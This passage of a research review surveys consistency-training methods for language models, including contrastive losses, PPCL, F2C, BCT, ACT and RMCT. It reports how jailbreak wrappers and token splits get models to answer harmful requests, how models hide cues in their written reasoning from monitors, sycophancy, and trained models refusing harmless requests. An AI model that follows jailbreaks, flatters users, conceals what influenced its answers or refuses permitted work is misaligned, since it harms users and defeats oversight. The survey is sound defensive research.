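If training moves the copies to distances of 0.1 and 0.8, the term falls to 0.3. With a margin m of 0.5, the term would already be zero at those distances and would stop moving the copies. Chen and colleagues found that both kinds of error fell as the margin approached 1.

When m = 1 and all the weights are 1, the two versions are the same because both terms equal 1 + d(x, xₛ) − d(x, xₐ). Any difference between their results at m = 1 must therefore come mostly from the weights.

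The contrastive term also discourages collapse, because a model that gives every sentence the same representation has a triplet term of m instead of zero. The contrastive term trains the model to represent the antonym copy differently from the original, but it doesn't teach the model the correct answer for that copy.

For BERT on sentence inference, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
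|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced, pairwise | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| Balanced, triplet | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Balanced training beat ordinary training on both attacks without losing accuracy. It still trades off antonym errors against synonym errors, but strikes a different balance from SAFER. The triplet version's error rate is 29 points lower than SAFER's on antonyms and 15 points higher on synonyms, so its total error rate is lower when more than about a third of the edits change the meaning. Raising the weight on the synonym pairs also raised antonym errors. Batch size no longer made much difference.

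Training and testing used the same kinds of word swap, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. A model could learn to react to dictionary antonyms and still overlook a missing "no". The negation experiment covered only models trained with SAFER.

### Other training on both kinds of edit

Wang and colleagues had already tried a similar remedy on the language model, before any fine-tuning for a task. They made two altered copies of each passage, one with about 40% of the words replaced by synonyms or related forms, the other with about 20% replaced by antonyms or random words. A contrastive term trained the model to give the synonym copy a representation close to the original's and the other copy a more distant one, and the model also learned to spot the replaced words.

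The resulting model was on average 1.6 points more accurate than RoBERTa on four sets of label-changing edits and 0.5 points more accurate on four sets of synonym attacks. The copies with opposite meanings seem to have mattered most. On a dataset about whether a statement supports a claim, RoBERTa got both the original and its edited version right in 65.0% of cases, and the new model in 72.2%. When Wang and colleagues replaced those copies with unrelated sentences, the figure was 65.9%. They chose training settings by results on the label-changing test sets, so the gains there may be somewhat inflated.

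Training only on meaning-changing edits can teach a model to rely on the edited words and ignore the rest. If a positive and a negative review differ only in one word, "good" or "terrible", the model can separate them by that word alone, and may then misread "This movie is not that good". To prevent this, *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a contrastive term that also pushes each review away from unrelated reviews with the opposite label, which differ from it in many words. Across four language models, this beat the other training methods on three of four outside datasets for sentiment and three of four for sentence inference, although some of the gains were slight.

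The closest match to a divergence penalty combined with meaning-changing edits comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can use the scores in training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model make one quality of an answer better or worse, such as its factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also trained it on pairs that should tie. If the two answers score s₁ and s₂, and σ is the function that turns the gap between scores into a probability of being better, the loss for a tie is

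L = −½ · [ln σ(s₁ − s₂) + ln σ(s₂ − s₁)]

This equals ln 2 plus the KL divergence between an even split and the model's prediction, so it is smallest when the scores are equal.

Paraphrasing an answer can produce a tie, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that it can also change the answer's content by accident. They prefer to take two answers to one question and pair them with an unrelated question, for which both are equally useless. The pair is valid because of how it is made, as with Wolf and colleagues' tokenisation.

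On a standard test of picking the better of two answers, a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 scored 87.8% with this training and 81.2% without it. Every version trained on both ties and quality changes did better than the version trained on quality changes alone, both on that test and under harmless rewording. Here invariance training made the model better at telling good answers from bad ones, probably because it stopped the model from relying on features such as length and formatting. On difficult chat questions, however, the method did worse than an earlier robust training method in three of six comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.3 points.

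## Fine-tuning language models on reworded prompts

Unlike a classifier, which receives only the text to classify, a large language model also receives an instruction. People word the same instruction in many ways, and a model that answers one wording correctly may fail on another. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding divergence penalties, by using targets taken from the model's own answers, and by simply training on more wordings. The penalties have usually added little to the benefit of training on varied wordings.

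### A penalty added to labelled examples

In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7b, an early open model from Meta, to interpret requests to voice assistants. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to write out the intent (set an alarm) and the details, or slots ("five am" is a time and "this week" is a date). They then altered the test requests by swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing, or replacing words with others that sound alike, as speech recognition software sometimes does.

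All three alterations made the model worse. Sound-alike words had the largest effect, cutting intent accuracy from 89.18% to 74.31% and the slot F1 score from 79.35 to 47.01. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses slots or marks wrong ones.

Their method, PPCL, trains on each request together with an altered copy:

L = λ₁ · CE(original, y) + λ₂ · CE(copy, y) + λ₃ · JS(original, copy)

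Both cross-entropy terms use the same correct answer y. The JS term compares the model's probabilities for the two answers token by token. Paraphrasing can change the length of the answer, so for paraphrases PPCL compares the probabilities averaged over all tokens. Averaging discards the order of the tokens. If the model marked a time and then a date for one wording, and a date and then a time for the other, the averages could be identical and the JS penalty zero. The cross-entropy on the copy would still correct the mistake.

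Qiang and colleagues tested the parts separately, training every version on the original requests as well. The table shows how much of the lost performance each version recovered, with the intent figure first and the slot figure second.

| Added to ordinary training | Sound-alikes | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS penalty only | 5% / 19% | 13% / 19% | 9% / 6% |
| Cross-entropy on the copies only | 46% / 55% | 60% / 47% | 31% / 45% |
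| Both (PPCL) | 47% / 62% | 73% / 85% | 57% / 60% |
| Cross-entropy on many more copies | 45% / 51% | 71% / 53% | 57% / 74% |

Most of the recovery came from the labels on the copies, and the JS penalty recovered little by itself. Adding the penalty to those labels raised the average recovery from 46% to 59% for intents and from 49% to 69% for slots. PPCL did about as well on intents as training on roughly ten times as many copies, and better on slots. But these percentages are based on the drop in performance relative to the original wording, so a model that became worse on the original wording would also appear to recover.

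To keep the copies valid, Qiang and colleagues protected important words from replacement, changed at most three words per request and discarded copies whose automatic similarity score fell below 0.85. One of their success examples suggests that these checks were too weak. A paraphrase turned "create an alarm for today at ten am" into "set a reminder for today at ten am". The ordinary model classified the reminder as a calendar entry, and the PPCL model classified it as an alarm. They count this as a repair, but the dataset has separate intents for alarms and calendar entries, and a person who asks for a reminder may want a calendar entry. In that case the ordinary model was right, and PPCL had taught the model to ignore a word that changed the request's meaning. PPCL also gives each copy the original's label, so an invalid copy trains the model on a wrong label as well as a wrong consistency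 target.

### A majority vote as the target

PPCL needs labelled examples. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, replaced the labels with the model's own majority answer. Their method, F2C, works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question in every available wording, of which there are 4 to 15 depending on the dataset.
2. If more than half of the wordings produce the same answer, that answer becomes the target. Otherwise training skips the question.
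3. Cross-entropy trains the model to give the target answer to every wording.
4. The wordings that produced the majority answer most confidently form a reference group. A KL penalty pulls the model's predictions for the other wordings towards the group's average, and a JS penalty keeps the group itself together.

Hejabi and colleagues call the last step representation alignment, although its loss compares output probabilities and not internal activations.

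Suppose the clinic's model is asked "Is this urgent?" in five different wordings, each followed by the note "Patient reports no chest pain", and it gives "routine" a probability of 90%, 80%, 70%, 55% and 30%. The model favors "routine" for four of the five wordings. The two most confident wordings form the reference group, with an average of 85%. The KL penalty is then about 0.07 for the wording at 70% and about 0.77 for the wording at 30%, so training mostly corrects the outlier. But if the note had read "Patient reports chest pain" and the model had produced the same five numbers, training would push its only correct answer toward "routine".

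Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get the same answer. The figures are averages over the datasets:

| Training | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 |
| Majority vote only | 78.5% | 55.9 |
| F2C | 78.5% | 56.5 |

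Swarm distillation, an earlier method, pulls the predictions for different wordings towards each other regardless of what the model answered, and it did not increase agreement. Training on the majority vote raised both F1 and agreement. Adding the divergence terms raised F1 by only another 0.6 points and did not increase agreement further. So in F2C, as in PPCL, most of the gain came from training every wording on a single answer.

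Majority voting works only if the majority answer is usually right. Before training, a majority answer existed for 93.9% of the validation questions, but those answers had an F1 score of only 59.5. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0%, but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. With Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, agreement on the same task rose from 59.5% to 65.1% and F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

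Elsewhere, the gains carried over to new tasks. When Hejabi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on one dataset and tested it on the others, F1 rose in 74 of the 80 train-test combinations and agreement rose in 64. They did not train on the three datasets with the weakest results, so these numbers cover only transfer from tasks on which the vote was fairly reliable.

### A controlled comparison

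Neither study compared its method with the full range of simpler ways to train on varied wordings. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) made that comparison in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, using four base models (Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B), which had not been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others whose tasks did not appear in training.

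Each dataset came with several templates, which are fixed wordings with a gap for the example. One question consists of the statement "My view of the movie screen was blocked" and two possible causes. Some templates are worded as a request for "the most plausible cause", and others as a request for help choosing between two options. Sadrieh and Štefánik checked the templates by hand and removed those that changed the task.

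They compared four ways of arranging the templates:

- **Single:** one template for each dataset, as in ordinary instruction training.
- **Shuffled:** all templates and examples in random order.
- **One at a time:** only one template in each batch.
- **All in one batch:** every version of an example in the same batch.

They also tested PPCL and CoIN, whose contrastive term pushes apart requests that look alike but mean different things.

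The main score measures how closely the model's written answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1. The table gives the average over all templates, the score with the best template for each dataset and the score with the worst:

| Training | Llama3.2-1B: average | Best | Worst | Qwen3-0.6B: average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.479 | 0.629 | 0.210 | 0.514 | 0.618 | 0.308 |
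| Shuffled | 0.531 | 0.623 | 0.310 | 0.554 | 0.632 | 0.406 |
| One at a time | 0.534 | 0.634 | 0.363 | 0.563 | 0.648 | 0.449 |
| All in one batch | 0.524 | 0.608 | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.627 | 0.452 |
| PPCL | 0.531 | 0.639 | 0.316 | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.368 |
| CoIN | 0.511 | 0.613 | 0.302 | 0.529 | 0.607 | 0.392 |

Training on one template at a time raised the worst-template score of Llama3.2-1B from 0.210 to 0.363. Five passes through the single-template data reached only 0.242, so longer training does not explain the gain. PPCL and CoIN also improved the worst case on both small models, but by less. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of the average score.

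The strategy with every version of an example in one batch shows why a narrow gap can mislead. On Llama3.2-1B its gap was 0.229, compared with 0.271 for one template at a time. Of that difference of 0.042, a lower best score accounts for 0.026 and a higher worst score for 0.016. On Qwen3-0.6B almost all of the narrowing came from a lower best score. The average was also slightly lower on both models. A developer who judged only by the gap would choose the strategy that made the models more consistent and slightly less able. (Both strategies still beat training on a single template.)

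Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the difference to conflicting gradients. They computed a separate gradient for each template and found that for 57–64% of the trained parameters, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs. When all the templates share a batch, the update averages these gradients, so opposing ones partly cancel.

The results were less clear for the larger models. On Llama3.1-8B, training on a single template gave a worst-template score of 0.519. Only CoIN did better, at 0.530, while PPCL scored 0.470. On a second measure, which only checks whether the model ranks the right option first, PPCL was the best method for that model, averaging 58.7% compared with 54.5% for a single template. On Qwen3-8B, CoIN had the highest average, 0.673 compared with 0.668 for shuffled templates.

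*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), makes a fuller comparison. PPCL was the best method on Llama3.1-8B but worse than a single-template baseline on both Qwen models. Sadrieh advises caution about Qwen3-8B because the training left its output layer unchanged. Sadrieh also prefers shuffling templates to using them one at a time, so the ranking of the simple strategies is uncertain. Both comparisons conclude that the extra losses of PPCL and CoIN are hard to justify.

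### Why the penalty did not carry over

PPCL could fail because it does not make the predictions more similar, or because similar predictions on the training tasks do not help on other tasks. To find out which, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the JS divergence between the models' predictions for different templates. They did this on new examples from the training tasks and on the unseen tasks. These are the figures for Llama3.2-1B at the start of the answer:

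| Training | Divergence, training tasks | Divergence, unseen tasks | Worst-template score, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.210 |
| Shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.310 |
| One at a time | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.363 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.316 |

PPCL had the lowest divergence on the training tasks and the highest on the unseen ones. On Llama3.1-8B, it again had the lowest divergence on the training tasks, but not on the unseen ones. On the Qwen models, it did not have the lowest divergence even on the training tasks. For those models, training on varied templates without any penalty had already removed most of the divergence, so PPCL had little left to remove.

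The table also shows that a model can have low divergence without being robust. On the unseen tasks, the model trained on a single template had the lowest divergence in the table but by far the lowest worst-template score. Sadrieh compared the methods on all four models and found that, on the training tasks, methods with lower divergence also tended to have answers that varied less between wordings, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. On the unseen tasks, the correlation was only 0.13.

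CoIN failed in a different way. Its contrastive term acts on the model's internal representation at the last token of the correct answer, where CoIN separated requests by meaning far better than any other method. This advantage almost vanished at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its own answer. When Sadrieh moved the contrastive term to that token, it produced the intended separation there, but the score did not improve on Llama3.2-1B and fell by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale on Qwen3-0.6B. The choice of token was therefore not the only problem.

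Better tuning might narrow some of these differences. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for every model and method, but they tested different weights for PPCL's penalty only on the two small models, and chose a weight of 1. On Qwen3-0.6B, weights from 0.1 to 10 gave similar results, while a weight of 100 lowered the average score from 0.509 to 0.353. They took CoIN's settings from its original paper without tuning them. They tested only one method of each kind, on models with at most eight billion parameters, and mostly on tasks with short answers.

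Prompt sensitivity may also be hard to remove because few templates are bad for every question. In the thesis, an average of 54% of the variation in a question's score came from the combination of question and template. Sadrieh therefore modified the training update, keeping for each parameter only the gradients whose sign matched the majority of templates. On the two small models, this roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question. Among six questions on which the ordinary model's answers had varied most, the modified model gave the same answer to every wording on four, but one of those four answers was wrong.

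### Different splits of the same text

Wolf and colleagues experimented with retokenisation, which splits the same text into different tokens. Unlike a paraphrase, a new split cannot change the correct reply. They wanted models that refuse harmful requests to keep refusing them however the text is split.

A frozen copy of the model receives the prompt in its normal split and generates a reply. The model in training receives the same prompt in eight random splits, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions over the tokens of that reply. To save computation, only the normal split and the two splits with the largest divergence contribute to the update. Another version instead matches activations at the last token of the prompt. Neither version uses labels. The training data mix ordinary instructions with harmful requests.

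The table gives results for OLMo-2-7B, an open model. The first column is the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply when an attacker chose the split. The second is the share of safe requests, such as a question that uses a violent word innocently, that the model refused because they resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Unsafe replies | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
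| Own replies, normal splits only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Outside answers and refusals, random splits | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Own replies, random splits | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| KL penalty, random splits | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Activation matching, random splits | 3.8% | 6.4% |

The model in the third row was trained on answers from an existing dataset, together with refusals of the harmful requests. It became as robust as the KL version, but lost more accuracy than any consistency-trained model on all three standard tests of ability. It refused about 9% of safe requests in one run and 11% in another. Unlike Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison, this one favours consistency training, probably because training a model on its own replies changes its other behaviour less. Ordinary training on the model's own replies did nearly as well as the KL penalty, so the penalty was not essential.

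The mix of prompts mattered a great deal. When Wolf and colleagues trained the KL version on ordinary instructions alone, unsafe replies fell only to 31.5%. When they trained it on harmful requests alone, the model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions and 61.4% of the safe requests that resemble harmful ones. Every pair of harmful requests was valid, but all of them called for refusal, so the model became excessively invariant and also refused requests it should have answered.

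Consistency training also lowered scores on standard tests. Wolf and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with school mathematics problems, of which the untrained model solved 75.9%. They also reduced the number of distinct training prompts, either keeping the number of splits per prompt the same or adding splits to make up for the missing prompts. The results for the KL version were:

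| Distinct prompts | Unsafe replies, same splits | Unsafe replies, extra splits | Maths score, same splits | Maths score, extra splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2% | – | −7.5 points | – |
| Half | 5.9% | 5.7% | −6.7 | −7.3 |
| A quarter | 5.4% | 6.4% | −21.9 | −33.8 |
| An eighth | 6.0% | 20.6% | −15.9 | −25.9 |

Extra splits did not make up for the missing prompts. With an eighth of the prompts, adding splits made the model less safe and worse at mathematics than simply training on less data. The penalty still worked as designed, and on new harmful requests the divergence between the normal and random splits fell from 0.205 before training to 0.015 or less in every condition. The model lost up to 34 points in mathematics, which a developer who watched only the consistency loss would not have noticed.

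One possible reason is that adding random splits reduced the normal split's weight in the update from a third to a seventeenth. But a version that matched activations at every layer and along the reply used the same weights and lost at most about 8 points. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty concentrates its changes on the activations that determine the next token, which the model also needs for other tasks. They have not tested this explanation, and each condition had only one training run.

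Some of the stability extended to changes not included in training. When eight characters in each harmful request were changed at random, OLMo without consistency training gave unsafe replies to 19.5% of the requests, while the KL version gave none. The KL version's refusal rate on ordinary instructions with the same kind of typos did not change, so it was not just refusing more in general. However, its refusal rate rose by 6.4 points on safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

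### Prompts whose meaning changes

None of these comparisons edited a prompt so that its correct answer changed and then checked whether consistency training had made the model more likely to miss the edit. Chen and colleagues ran that kind of test on BERT in 2022 and found a drawback that ordinary accuracy had hidden. That drawback has not been measured for prompt-robustness training. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (Yang et al., 2026) trains on pairs of clean and noisy prompts and reports higher average accuracy on a benchmark of noisy prompts, where a model again does well by ignoring changes.

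Hejabi and colleagues checked whether F2C had blurred the differences between classes inside the model. On one sentence-inference task, the average distance between the two classes rose from 0.028 to 0.032, and the average distance of examples from the centre of their own class fell from 0.022 to 0.018, so F2C did not collapse the classes into one. This is only indirect evidence that the model still detects real differences, because examples from different classes differ in many words, and the model could have stopped responding to one of those words without the averages showing it.

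Wolf and colleagues' safe requests are a stricter test because they look similar to harmful ones. The KL version of OLMo refused hardly more of them than OLMo did before fine-tuning, but every fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B refused more than the original model did. These prompts also test only one kind of distinction.

The best evidence on whether F2C training teaches a model to ignore words that matter may come from WinoGrande, a dataset not designed to test this. It is a large collection of sentences modelled on pairs such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small". That one word decides whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, so a model that ignored it would answer both sentences alike and get one wrong. After F2C training, Llama-3.2-3B's agreement between prompt wordings on WinoGrande rose from 80.9% to 98.9%, and its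 F1 score rose from 52.2 to 66.8. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned to ignore such words in general. But many WinoGrande sentences have no partner in the dataset, and Hejabi and colleagues did not score pairs together, so the model may still miss some words that reverse an answer.

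## Fine-tuning language models to ignore cues in the prompt

Unlike a typo, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" adds information to a prompt. A developer who trains a model to ignore that sentence has decided that the information should not affect the answer. The decision is easy for a question of fact, because a user's opinion does not change the correct answer. It is harder for the clinic's notes. If a note ends "I'm fairly sure it's indigestion", the remark may be uninformative, or it may come from a patient who has had indigestion for years and knows the feeling.

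Most of the experiments concern jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A jailbreak is text, such as a fictional scene, placed around a harmful request to get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The model usually behaves well on the clean prompt, which lacks the jailbreak text or the sycophancy cue, so its behaviour there can serve as the target. The studies mostly compare BCT, which fine-tunes a model on its own clean-prompt answers, with ACT, which penalises differences between the model's internal activations on the clean and altered prompts. Few of them put a divergence penalty on the model's outputs.

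### Wrong suggestions from the user

Irpan and colleagues tried BCT and ACT on four open Gemma models from Google and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, with its separate reasoning step switched off. In training, each wrapped prompt added a user's preference for a wrong option to a multiple-choice question. For the test, the researchers inserted wrong suggestions into MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and counted how often the model did not pick the suggested option. They also scored each model on the unmodified exam. All figures are percentages:

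| Model | Resists wrong suggestion: untrained | BCT | ACT | MMLU: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

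Both methods raised the Gemma models' resistance to sycophancy by 10 to 15 points. MMLU scores held steady or rose slightly, except with ACT on the smallest model. Gemini had less room to improve. BCT raised its resistance by about three points and ACT by less than one, while its MMLU score fell by 1.2 and 2.5 points respectively. The claim that these methods reduce sycophancy without lowering MMLU scores therefore holds well for Gemma but only approximately for Gemini.

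The source of the target answers mattered more than the choice between BCT and ACT. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on answers to the same kind of question from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, Gemini's MMLU score fell to 66.4% and its resistance to 81.4%. A model that learns from its own clean answers avoids copying a weaker model's mistakes.

These scores cannot show whether a model has learned to reject whatever answer the user suggests, because the user in the test is always wrong and the unmodified exam contains no suggestions.

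### Wrappers around harmful requests

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in ways such as giving the model a role to play or placing the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. After training, they measured the attack success rate, here the share of wrapped harmful requests that the model answered. They also measured how often it answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies. On samples weighted towards hard cases, the researchers agreed with 91% of its verdicts on unsafe answers and 79% of its verdicts on needless refusals.

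For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages over two test sets of each kind were:

| Training | Wrapped harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but it raised Gemini's refusals of harmless requests from about 6% to about 25%. ACT caused fewer of these refusals than BCT but let through almost seven times as many harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues suspect that ACT teaches the model to recognise unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses. Combining the two losses gave almost the same result as BCT alone, perhaps because BCT's gradient was much larger than ACT's.

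The harmless sets contain only 191 prompts, so BCT's 75.5% could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 84%. These prompts were also designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals. The increase in needless refusals also varies by model. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut the average attack success rate from about 66% to 15%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from about 95% to 91%. On Gemini, some of the BCT settings tested gave smaller safety gains but fewer needless refusals, and a different selection rule would have favoured them.

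The training pairs probably explain much of the over-refusal. Every target response is a refusal, so a model can fit the data by refusing anything in a wrapper, without learning to judge the request inside. The retokenisation experiments of Wolf and colleagues support this explanation. Their model refused most safe look-alikes after training on harmful requests alone, but not when they mixed in ordinary instructions.

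Developers normally add examples of harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods on their own. They expect that mixing in such examples suitably would fix the refusals, but they did not test this. Wolf and colleagues' result makes it plausible, though it may not carry over to fictional frames, which have meaning, unlike token splits. The most useful addition would be harmless requests inside the same kind of wrapper, since they would show the model that the wrapper does not determine the answer.

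Part of a wrapper can also be a legitimate request. If a user asks the model to speak as a boastful expert, the model can stay in that role while withholding dangerous instructions. Gemini did this more often after ACT than after BCT, when it tended to refuse flatly. Those refusals were safe, but they ignored the role as well as the pressure to answer.

Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained to ignore cues in the prompt "might mis-generalize by ignoring too much information". They found little effect on instruction-following overall, but they describe their tests as incomplete and say attention to detail may suffer more than the results suggest.

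### Other cues and other parts of the network

In 2026, Gautam and colleagues applied consistency training to the attention weights (AttCT) and MLP states (MLPCT) inside each layer. They also applied it to cues other than opinions and wrappers. Averaged over five open models, AttCT cut the rate of biased answers on their held-out sycophancy test to about 2% of its original level, and MLPCT cut it to 19%. Both did better than BCT. But none of the consistency methods solved sycophancy on a separate benchmark from Anthropic.

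Their persona test gives the clearest sign of lost benign behaviour. A prompt lists harmless facts about a person, such as a birthplace, a hobby and a favourite food. As the facts accumulate, the model starts to answer as that person and may adopt their views. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts with facts about Hitler, using its answers without those facts as the reference. They then tested it on 24 harmful personas, including dictators and film villains, and 20 harmless ones, such as Marie Curie and Mozart. Another language model scored the replies for safety from 0 to 100.

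With 32 facts in the prompt, the results were:

| Training | Claims a harmful identity | Safety score, harmful personas | Claims a harmless identity | Safety score, harmless personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any persona but lowered its score on the harmless ones from 90 to 60. Gautam, Shah and colleagues report in a summary of the work that this model could no longer engage constructively with facts about harmless people. The size of the loss is uncertain because all 20 harmless personas scored exactly 60 and all 24 harmful ones exactly 100, which suggests the model was giving stock replies.

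BCT kept a perfect safety score, but it too stopped the model from adopting harmless personas. Training on facts about Gandhi gave the same result as training on facts about Hitler, so the model had learned not to adopt any identity from biographical facts. That may be the right behaviour here, since the test asked "What is your name?" and nobody had asked the model to play a part. The researchers do not report whether the model would still play Marie Curie for a history class if asked.

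Training against one problem could also make another worse. Gemma models begin to write as if distressed after a user rejects their answers many times in a row. Fine-tuning one of them with BCT towards calm replies cut its average frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but the share of harmful requests it answered in a jailbreak test rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure. This is a good response to repeated rejection but a bad one when a user presses for something dangerous.

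The results also depend heavily on the training set-up. In the same comparison, BCT on jailbreaks cut that model's sycophancy by more than half but left its jailbreak rate at 51%, no better than the 49% before training. Irpan and colleagues had greatly reduced jailbreaks with BCT on the same base model, Gemma 3 27B.

### Cues that the model stops mentioning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what influenced the answer. BCT can make this reasoning less informative. The target response comes from the clean prompt, which has no cue, so it never mentions one. If the model begins its response to a cued prompt with "The user's argument for B seems weak", training penalises that sentence even though it is accurate and useful.

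Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether models learn to hide a cue that still changes their answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on questions paired with someone else's argument for a wrong option. They then tested six kinds of cue on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. To measure hiding, they counted how often, when the cue had changed the answer, the reply contained anything that would make no sense without the cue.

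After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often, both for the trained cue and, on average, for the five others. Control training on clean prompts alone left the rate close to its original level, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the drop.

Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), specifies which behaviour should stay the same and leaves the rest of the reply free. For each question the model writes 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it. Suppose it picks the cued option in 40% of the answers with the cue and in 5% of those without. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer to the cued prompt the reward

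r = −(p − p_ref) · (T − p)

where p is the rate with the cue (0.40), p_ref the rate without it (0.05), and T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 otherwise. An answer that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that does not gets +0.14. As the two rates come together, the reward shrinks to zero. The reward depends only on the final choice, so the model may discuss the cue as much as it likes.

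BCT reduced cue-following more than RMCT on the trained cue. With Llama, the two methods did equally well on the other five cues. With GPT-OSS, only RMCT clearly reduced cue-following on average across those five, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation. After RMCT, GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often, but RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue.

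The models got at most about a quarter of the exam questions right even without a cue, so some of the switches towards the cued option were probably chance. The measure of mentions is generous because it counts oblique references that a human monitor might miss. RMCT needed fewer questions than BCT in these experiments, 64 compared with at least 2,000, but it required 16,384 sampled answers.

Matching rates does not prevent collapse to a single answer, since a model that always picks D has the same rate with and without a cue. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with RMCT to reply with a single letter, training collapsed this way at most of the learning rates they tried. Even the version they kept answered D to 54% of questions without a cue. Imran and colleagues propose an optional extra reward that holds the rate without a cue near its starting value, but they did not use it in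 their experiments.

### When the cue is right

Users are often right, so a useful model resists a wrong suggestion when it knows the answer and accepts a right one when it does not. The earlier studies of BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT tested only wrong suggestions. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 questions and tested both right and wrong suggestions.

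They first confirmed that the methods work against wrong suggestions. The table gives the share of questions on which a wrong cue changed a right answer to the cued one, for the trained kind of cue and as an average over five other kinds:

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
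| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

They then took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue and added a cue to either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each cue on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less often, and the correct cue had lost about as much influence as the wrong one. Across the four methods, the correct cue's loss ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the wrong cue's.

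A model that does not know the answer to a question cannot tell a right suggestion from a wrong one, so a test on such questions alone is unlikely to show much discrimination. A second comparison is fairer because it includes questions that the model can answer. It compares the fall in helpful influence, on questions the model got wrong, with the fall in harmful influence, on questions it got right. A model that ignored suggestions only when it knew the answer would lose mostly the harmful influence. Instead, the helpful influence fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the harmful influence, except for BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because the harmful influence barely fell.

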